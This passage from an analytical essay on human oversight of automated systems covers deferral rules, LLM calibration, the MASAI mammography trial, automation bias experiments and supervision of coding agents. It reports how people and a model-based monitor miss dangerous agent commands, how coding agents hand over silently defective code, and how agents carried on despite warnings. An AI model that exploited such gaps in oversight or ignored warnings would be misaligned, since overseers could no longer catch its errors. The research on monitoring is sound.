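Suppose a clinic faxes a chart so blurred that the machine and the reviewer would each get it wrong 30% of the time. The simple rule sends the case to the reviewer, because 30% is far above the threshold of 0.25%. The new rule doesn't, because the reviewer would do no better. The sensible step is to ask for another copy, but neither rule includes that option.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train the model and the deferral rule together. Its training objective leads to the best possible rule if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. Getting enough data is difficult for rare cases. A type of exception that occurs four times in 100,000 past cases has almost no influence on training, and those four cases may be labelled wrongly if nobody noticed the mistake at the time.

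### How well a language model's confidence finds its errors

A procedure can ask a language model how confident it is and send the case to a person when the figure is low. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested the stated confidence of five models, including GPT-4, and found that they were generally overconfident. They mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five.

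Such figures are too coarse for the insurer's threshold. A confidence of 95% implies a 5% chance of error, 20 times the threshold, so the case goes to a person. Only answers given with 100% confidence would pass, and all of those would, including the wrong ones.

Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with methods that use the model's internal probabilities. They measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The internal methods did only slightly better, at 0.605 against 0.522 for stated confidence.

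Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues found that frequently repeated answers were more often correct, while stated confidence tended to exceed accuracy. But repetition doesn't help with every kind of error. A model asked a hundred times whether patient A has type 2 diabetes would correctly answer yes each time, even if there were an error elsewhere in the case.

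These models are now old. Both studies found that more capable models had better-calibrated confidence, so current ones are probably better calibrated. But it would be hard to show that they are calibrated well enough for a threshold of 0.25%. If the true error rate is 0.1%, someone has to check 10,000 answers to find about ten errors, and those ten would reveal little about a rare type of case.

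### Handover needs a mechanism

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including the assumption that a system will hand atypical cases to a person. The paper covers systems built on written rules as well as AI.

The EDPS gives two reasons why a case may not reach a person. Designers can't foresee every situation, so a system often can't reliably assess whether a case is beyond its abilities. And even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless someone has built an explicit mechanism for passing the case to a person. When Dip and colleagues warned agents about suspect counts, most of the agents likewise carried on.

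The EDPS gives the example of an automated check of welfare eligibility that should alert an official when a case doesn't fit the criteria. It mentions income records that conflict with the income an applicant declared, and hardship that the applicant has not documented. A script can easily detect the conflict by comparing two numbers. Undocumented hardship is much harder to detect because the documents don't mention it. The applicant would need an open field to describe it, like the one needed in patient A's case.

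The EDPS also recommends that systems give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale for each decision. This helps when the system is unsure, but for patient A the score would be high and the rationale ("has type 2 diabetes") would be true. The EDPS also warns that explanations often clarify routine decisions without exposing a system's limits in unusual ones, which can give users false confidence. The EDPS bases its argument about handover on reasoning and reported incidents, and doesn't estimate how often handovers fail.

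### When rules replace reviews

*Guarded Commits* reports some measurements of what happens when a procedure decides which reviews to skip. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a system that requires a recorded approval before an AI agent takes a step that is hard to undo, such as publishing an article. The approval can come from a person, an earlier decision on a matching case, or a rule that allows certain cases through.

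Bindschaedler and colleagues tested three configurations on 271,035 records of past human decisions. "Fresh review" sends every case to a person. "Cache only" reuses an earlier decision when the new case matches an old one on a fixed set of details. "Cache + rules" also applies the rules. The records covered 33,056 software changes by AI agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages from Wikimedia's translation tool, and 1,447 suggestions by a writing assistant. Because people had already decided every case, the researchers could compare each skipped review with the actual decision.

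| Material | Configuration | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes | Cache only | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Software changes | Cache + rules | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | Cache only | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Translations | Cache + rules | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | Cache only | 72.0% | about 38% |

No rule covered the writing suggestions, so adding rules changed nothing for them. For software changes, the rule about documentation files let the system skip far more reviews with very little disagreement.

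Reusing earlier decisions gave surprisingly poor results outside software. Translations counted as a match only if they shared the source text, language pair and policy version, but the person had still decided differently in about a third of cases. Reviewers may differ in taste, or the surrounding article may have affected the decision. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that reuse is safe only if the match covers everything relevant to the decision, or a separate check covers the rest.

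The rule for translations did worse still. It let a passage through without review if the passage was short, used the agreed glossary terms, had its structure intact and came from a subject area considered low-risk. This saved an additional 8.21% of all reviews, but the cases where the person had decided differently rose by 5.20% of the total:

$$\frac{5.20}{8.21} \approx 63\%$$

There were about 12,300 disagreements among some 19,400 passages. The automatic checks covered glossary terms, length and structure, but not whether the translation read well. Bindschaedler and colleagues searched all 25,004 disagreements among skipped translation reviews, including those from reused decisions, for signs of what people had changed. They found that people had smoothed awkward wording in 1,768 cases, moved phrases in 1,531 and changed a term in 145. The search did not explain the other 86%, and nobody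 checked its labels by hand.

The 63% disagreement rate is probably well above the rate of real mistakes, because people who edit translations often change things that were acceptable. Bindschaedler and colleagues still call the rule an unsafe way to skip reviews for a whole class of cases.

They could trace the problem to one rule because their system records which rule let each case through, and because they had human decisions to compare against. In live use, a skipped case has no human decision, so the disagreement would go unnoticed unless someone sampled the skipped cases. The final check before publication wouldn't help, because it confirms only that a valid rule approved the passage. As a safeguard, they require anyone who writes such a rule to state which cases it covers, what its checks test, which failures they don't test for and how to reverse a mistake. If someone had written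 "does not test fluency" beside the translation rule, its weakness would have been fairly obvious.

### Routing mammograms by risk score

The best evidence that routing can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI software helped decide how many radiologists would read the scan.

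In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a design in which software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. If the software fails to produce a score, the scan gets the standard double reading. Radiologists can see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marks suspicious areas. The radiologists make the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

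An analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows where the cancers were:

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |
| No score | 306 | 2 | 0 |

The score concentrated the second readings effectively, as 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers found. Across the whole trial, the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings than the standard group, and radiologists found 338 cancers in it, compared with 262 in the standard group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025).

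The routing could increase the number of cancers found and still cause radiologists to miss others, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the final count as 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

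*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. A reduction is more likely than an increase, but the trial didn't establish one. Screening found 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

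The trial tested the routing and the marks together, so the marks may account for much of the improvement. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, at a centre where most radiologists were experienced. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Gommers as saying the study doesn't support replacing health professionals with AI.

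For the insurer with 100,000 claims, the most important difference is that a radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, and the score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too. If no one had read the scans that scored 1 to 9, screening would have missed the 36 cancers found in that group, 15% of the total. The single reader could also use information that the score didn't include. Of the 440 women recalled from this group, 114 were recalled because of symptoms they had reported, such as a lump.

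It might still be reasonable not to have a radiologist read the scans with the lowest scores. Radiologists read about 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7 for each cancer they found. Under the rule $pC > r$, these readings are worthwhile if missing a cancer costs more than 5,000 times as much as one reading, or $25,000 at an assumed $5 per reading. Most health systems would probably put the cost of a missed cancer higher than that, but a shortage of radiologists raises the real cost of a reading.

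*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian examinations, which estimated that sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist after an initial AI reading could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The MASAI figures are similar, with scores of 1 to 7 covering 76% of the scans and 2.5% of the cancers found.

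France's Institut national du cancer summarises a prospective trial of 31,301 women in which AI alone cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers also ran standard double reading on the same women's scans. The AI strategy reduced the workload by 63.6%. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, it also increased cancer detection by over 15% and recalls by around 14%. Overall detection could rise even if the AI missed some cancers in the scans it cleared alone, provided that AI support helped radiologists find enough additional cancers in the rest.

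A second reading also helps little with some cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave its top score to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of the interval cancers. So more than half of the cancers that had escaped radiologists would not have qualified for a second reading under MASAI's rule. Many were probably not visible at the time, since only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

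A different test may help more than another reader for cancers that a mammogram doesn't show. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which used AI to identify high-risk women among those with negative mammograms. The women who then had an MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth that of the others. An insurer could similarly send some approved claims to a person who has the full chart instead of the four fields the code used.

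## What people miss when they watch a reliable process

Someone watching the process may still notice an exception that sets off no flag. The worked example didn't allow for this. Psychologists have tested such watchers for decades, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and have found that people notice some failures, at least when these show on a display. Wrongly decided insurance claims usually don't show on a display.

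Three separate effects can make a watcher miss a failure. Vigilance declines with time, so people watching for a rare signal miss it more often after half an hour than at the start, even without any automation. Complacency means checking an automated process less often than its actual error rate warrants. A complacent person may be awake but looking elsewhere. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to treat the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety, despite contrary evidence.

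Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a claims reviewer upholds a wrong denial because the software recommended it. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm went off. For example, a supervisor might see the month's payments double but assume that the script would have flagged a problem.

It is hard for an observer to tell why someone followed wrong automated advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) point out in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that some people follow it because they never checked it, which closely resembles complacency. Others see the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway. Showing people more evidence might help only the first group, since the second has already seen it.

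### Simulated cockpits and highways

The best-known evidence of complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In the study, 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine dealt with engine malfunctions. They also had to monitor the routine and step in when it missed a malfunction.

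For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants detected 33% of the malfunctions the routine missed when its reliability was constant, compared with 82% when its reliability varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

When people only had to monitor, they detected almost every failure, and the routine's reliability made no difference. They had trouble when other tasks competed for their attention. Someone supervising an insurer's script is likely to have other work, and the script applies the same rules all day, which is closer to the constant condition than to the changing one.

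In that experiment, about one malfunction in eight went unnoticed even with the better routine. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures much rarer, with only one in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who had all three tasks noticed it. More people noticed the failure when it happened in the first ten minutes than when it happened in the last ten.

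Some of that decline was probably ordinary loss of vigilance, because a group doing a simple visual task without automation also got worse. But automation seems to have had a separate effect. People with three tasks were better at noticing engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually than at noticing the failure of an automated system. People who only monitored the automation did equally well early and late.

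Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* that people monitored automation less well as it became more reliable. De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) found a similar problem in a driving simulator study, *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the Automated Highway System*. When another vehicle cut in dangerously close in front, the automated car failed to react, and only half of the 20 drivers took over.

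### Is complacency a real explanation?

In *Detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task with and without computer aiding*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) looked for complacency and didn't find it. People watched a simulated radar display for two hours, some of them with software that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The software failed once early and once late, and people who had relied on it noticed the conflicts it missed about as well as people who had worked without it.

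The radar watchers had only one task, so this result fits the later ones if complacency mainly arises when people have several things to do. But it shows that reliable automation doesn't make everyone inattentive, and someone with only one process to watch may do well for a couple of hours.

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) call complacency a folk model, a familiar label that sounds like an explanation. Investigators say that an operator missed a warning because of complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. This kind of explanation can fit any accident.

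The objection works against many accident reports, but less well against experiments that measure where people look. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) take this approach in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treating complacency as a matter of how people divide their attention between tasks. Researchers can record how often people check a gauge before anything goes wrong, then see whether those who check less also miss more problems. Manzey and colleagues report that this was the usual pattern in their earlier studies.

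Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and complacency* that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some events while looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore does not show that a person was complacent unless we also know how often they should have looked.

For a very reliable script, the answer may be "almost never". The one in the worked example got 20 of 100,000 claims wrong. If an undetected error costs $2,000, as before, checking a claim picked at random saves, on average,

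$$\frac{20}{100{,}000} \times 2{,}000 = 0.40$$

or 40 cents, much less than the $5 that a review costs. Someone who opens hardly any of the claims is not complacent under this definition, and will still miss nearly all of the 20 exceptions. Telling this person to be more attentive would waste money, unless they had some way to tell which claims to open.

### From one failure in eight to one in 5,000

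None of these experiments measured how well people detect failures as rare as the script's. A routine that misses 12% of malfunctions fails 600 times as often as a script that gets 0.02% of claims wrong.

At the lower rate, a person who spent ten seconds on each claim would encounter an error about once every 14 hours. To measure the detection rate directly to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 100 errors, or some 1,400 hours of watching. Molloy and Parasuraman avoided this by testing many people on one failure each. But their participants had seen the automation work for less than 30 minutes when it failed, while a claims supervisor may have seen the same script run without trouble for a year.

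Bailey and Scerbo's results suggest that people would detect a smaller share of failures at a rate of one in 5,000 than at one in eight, but we can only guess how much smaller. Professionals know their systems better than most experimental subjects do and have more reason to care about a mistake. On the other hand, people in an experiment probably suspect that something will go wrong, because otherwise there would be little point in testing them.

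The kind of failure matters at least as much as the rate. The engine malfunctions appeared on the participants' screens, so anyone who looked at the right moment could see them. When a claims script fails silently, a supervisor sees only a rising count of completed claims. The supervisor could notice 5,000 wrong denials in a daily total, but not 20 spread over a month. The worked example's zero therefore seems about right for scattered exceptions, unless the supervisor opens individual cases.

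### Looking at the case and still following the machine

Opening the case doesn't always help either. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to cross-check.

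At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20.4%) accepted the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start (4.5%).

Six of these 11 students had not looked at some of the information they needed. The other five had looked at all of it, so a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Such a log can therefore prove that a person or an AI agent skipped a case, but not that they understood it.

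The students were beginners, and their error rate was at the low end for this type of experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same kind of aid in which between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. They also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right, but when it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid. They followed the aid even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. Wrong information caused more harm when the aid recommended what to do than when it only reported where the ice was.

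Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether AI suggestions have the same effect on radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. They saw a suggested rating for each scan, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

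| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from losing the help that a right suggestion gives a radiologist, rather than from harm done by the AI. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and an error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would tolerate. Radiologists in the MASAI trial saw the software's risk scores too, and that trial found no sign of an increase in interval cancers. Advice that is usually right can do more good than harm even if people follow it too readily, but the harm falls on the exceptional cases where it is wrong.

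A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), has a better comparison because the same nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without the AI to 14 with it, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

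Experience protected people completely in one study and partly in the other. This is a problem for an organisation that automates its routine cases, because its staff then lose practice, as Bainbridge described.

### People supervising AI agents

A person working with an AI agent watches a process that usually succeeds and often comes with fluent explanations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions said that these checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code.

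The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them accepted the code without looking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the required check. But in 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again would not necessarily have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. To choose that test, a person has to suspect that refunds might be a problem.

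In another five tasks, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what the output meant, much like the students who looked at the right gauges and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the defects and beginners 16.7%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

These figures are for people who knew their task was to hand over correct code. In everyday use, supervision often means answering a series of requests for permission. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked users to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That could be reasonable, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans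 Claude proposes before it starts work.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a normal request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading vigilance or growing trust could explain the difference, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

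The company compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a model reads each command and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change as sessions went on. The published totals show how the two overlapped:

| | Model blocked it | Model let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the model blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, instead of 6. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to only 943. The commands that the model missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

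Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to support a change to the product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from approving a bad command. A developer protecting a company's database would probably be more careful. The programmer Simon Willison finds it believable that constant requests wear people down, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

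### Approving more and interrupting more

Experienced users approve more automatically, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

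Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. The Decoder, an AI news site, is more skeptical and says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions could have risen without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing, but a user who has turned approvals off can only interrupt. In the extreme case where people interrupt only in sessions without approvals, doubling the share of those sessions would by itself double the interruption rate from 5% to 10%, which is close to what Anthropic found.

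In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these corrections must have caught real errors. But people generally interrupt because they have noticed something, and a silent failure leaves little to notice. The data can't show how many errors users let pass, because nobody knew which turns contained one. Anthropic also had Claude classify the sessions, and privacy limits prevented it from checking those classifications against the underlying conversations.

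### What helps

Experiencing a failure makes people more careful, at least for a while. In the life-support experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues varied how many correct diagnoses each group of 22 students saw before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Never saw an earlier failure | Saw a failure at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 accepted the wrong diagnosis | 0 accepted it |
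| 20 | 3 accepted it | 2 accepted it |

Nearly all of the benefit was in the groups that saw only five correct diagnoses. In the groups that saw 20, the difference was a single student. The numbers are too small to prove that the effect faded, and students who had seen a failure checked slightly more of the information they needed throughout (97.4% compared with 92.0%).

Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern over a much shorter period. When a silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after an obvious failure than before one.

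If the effect does fade, a single training session won't be enough. An organisation could regularly plant known errors among the cases that people watch or review, and tell them afterwards what they missed. In the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Practice at the tasks could explain some of that increase. Planted errors also let the organisation measure what share of errors people catch, which is useful even if nobody improves. The organisation has to be able to remove each planted error before it causes harm.

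Warnings seem to be a weak substitute. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student to cross-check, and Dissanayake and colleagues told every participant that the supplied checks were incomplete.

The cockpit experiments give good support for reducing the number of competing tasks, since people who only monitored did far better. But paying someone only to watch is expensive, and the benefit may not last a full shift, since the sessions lasted only 30 minutes. For a script that runs in seconds, it makes more sense to give someone an uninterrupted hour afterwards to examine a selection of the results.

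Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who supervise AI agents, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the work itself. They also want developers to build in pauses at important moments. The older experiments give some indirect support for varying people's roles, because participants noticed more malfunctions when they controlled the engines themselves. A claims department could have each reviewer decide some ordinary claims every week without seeing the script's answer. No one has yet tested whether this would help reviewers catch the script's mistakes.

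After the mammography study, Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Probabilities have the same weakness as the confidence scores the EDPS recommends, because a reviewer who sees 99% beside a wrong result would probably be more likely to agree with it.

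Organisations can also ask people fewer questions. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual commands, perhaps partly because plans come up less often and are easier to relate to what users want. The high rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they catch errors, since they may reject a plan as a matter of taste. The experiment with dangerous commands didn't suggest that people read requests for permission.

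### When the law requires a person to watch

Many laws and official policies rely on human oversight to make automated decisions acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that this makes the policies worse than ineffective, because they give agencies a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise look too unreliable and give the public a false sense of security. When a system causes harm, the blame can fall on the official who was supposed to be watching it rather than on those who chose to use it.

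Weak oversight is better than none if the system would be used anyway. In the life-support experiment, most students rejected the wrong diagnosis, and in the programming study people fixed two in five defects. Green's argument depends on cases where officials or voters would have rejected the system without the promise of a human check, and it is hard to establish how often this happens. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the system goes into use.

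Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent current requirement of this kind. It applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, and override or stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

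Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since the warnings did little in the experiments. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a regulator could ask for evidence, but the article sets no detection rate that overseers must reach. A provider could meet such a request by planting errors and recording how many the overseers catch, or could try to meet it with a training slide about automation bias.

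The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as those used for public benefits, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

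Many fixed procedures will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 would not require a benefits office to have someone oversee an eligibility script written by a person. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if a language model wrote the same script, although the script would make the same mistakes.

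## Why reviewers miss rare cases they do examine

People miss rare things even in pictures they can study freely. A reviewer who opens a flagged claim does have an advantage over someone watching a count of completed claims go up, because the claim stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about cancer screening, where experts can study a scan for as long as they like, whereas people in the older vigilance experiments watched for a signal that soon vanished.

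Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The 12 observers each searched 2,000 pictures in the 1% condition, so each had only about 20 tools to find.

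Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It also affects professional searchers, including the airport staff tested in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013). In the worked example, reviewers were assumed to recognise 70% of the exceptions they see, which happens to match the result for tools at 1% prevalence.

### Sensitivity and threshold

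A reviewer can miss an exception because it looks much like an ordinary case, or because they want strong evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. It represents how wrong a case looks to the reviewer as a number $x$. For ordinary cases, $x$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For exceptions, the mean is higher and the standard deviation is the same.

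Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages. The threshold (researchers usually call it the criterion) is the value of $x$ above which the reviewer reports a problem. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2, the results depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Exceptions recognised | Ordinary cases wrongly queried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |

The reviewer tells exceptions from ordinary cases equally well in both rows, but queries fewer of each kind with the higher threshold.

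Sensitivity depends on what the reviewer can see as well as on their skill. A reviewer who receives a policy document as plain text, without the strikethrough, has zero sensitivity to the struck-out clause. Moving the threshold can't help, because they would still query that clause only as often as any other. The same is true of patient A if the reviewer sees the four fields but not the chart.

### The best threshold

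The best threshold depends on how common exceptions are and what each kind of error costs. Let $p$ be the prevalence, $M$ the cost of a miss, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $d$ the sensitivity. An exception is $e^{dx - d^2/2}$ times as likely as an ordinary case to give the impression $x$. Querying a case is therefore worthwhile when

$$p \times e^{dx - d^2/2} \times M > (1-p) \times F$$

Taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives the best threshold:

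$$x > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{F}{M}\right)$$

This is the same weighing of costs that decides whether to send a case to a person at all, applied to the reviewer's own judgement. For a sensitivity of 2, it gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Exceptions missed | Ordinary cases wrongly queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
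| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |

At 1% prevalence, with equal costs for misses and false alarms, even an ideal reviewer misses about 90% of the exceptions. This is because approving everything without looking would be wrong in only 1% of cases, and the ideal reviewer's error rate is barely lower, at 0.95%. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the higher cost exactly offsets the rarity, and the likelihood ratio needed to flag a case returns to 1.

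A rough calculation suggests the people looking for tools weren't simply careless. If their false alarms were about as common as their misses when half of the pictures contained a tool, their sensitivity (d′) was about 3. At 1% prevalence, an ideal observer with that sensitivity trying to minimize errors would miss about 53% of the tools, while the actual observers missed 30%.

Part of the prevalence effect is a reasonable response to the wrong incentives. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that rejecting a bag at an airport usually leads to a search by hand. A hand search does far less harm than letting a bomb through. But screeners often take only about six seconds per image, with a queue of passengers worried about missing their flights. They feel the effects of a false alarm right away,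 and most will never encounter a bomb.

A claims reviewer may be in a similar position. If they query a sound claim, the claimant complains about the delay, but if they approve a bad one, they will probably never hear about it. An organisation can try to change these incentives. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that rewards reduced the prevalence effect.

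### What this means for 100,000 claims

The rarer the exceptions, the higher a reviewer's sensitivity must be for changing the threshold to help. Suppose a miss costs $2,000, as before, and a false alarm costs $20 because a senior colleague must recheck the claim. In the worked example, a model checked all 100,000 claims and flagged 2,016, of which 16 were real exceptions. The table compares reviewers who examine only the flagged claims with reviewers who examine every claim, assuming each uses the best threshold.

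| What reviewers examine | Sensitivity | Exceptions recognised | Ordinary claims wrongly queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,016 alarms, 16 of them real | 2 | 13 | 266 |
| 100,000 claims, 20 of them exceptions | 2 | 3 | 156 |
| 100,000 claims, 20 of them exceptions | 4 | 17 | 145 |

With a sensitivity of 2, reviewers who examine every claim and set their threshold to minimize total cost find only three of the 20 exceptions. They could find 17 by lowering the threshold to 1, but they would also wrongly query almost 16,000 claims, at a cost of more than $300,000. Missing all 20 exceptions would cost $40,000.

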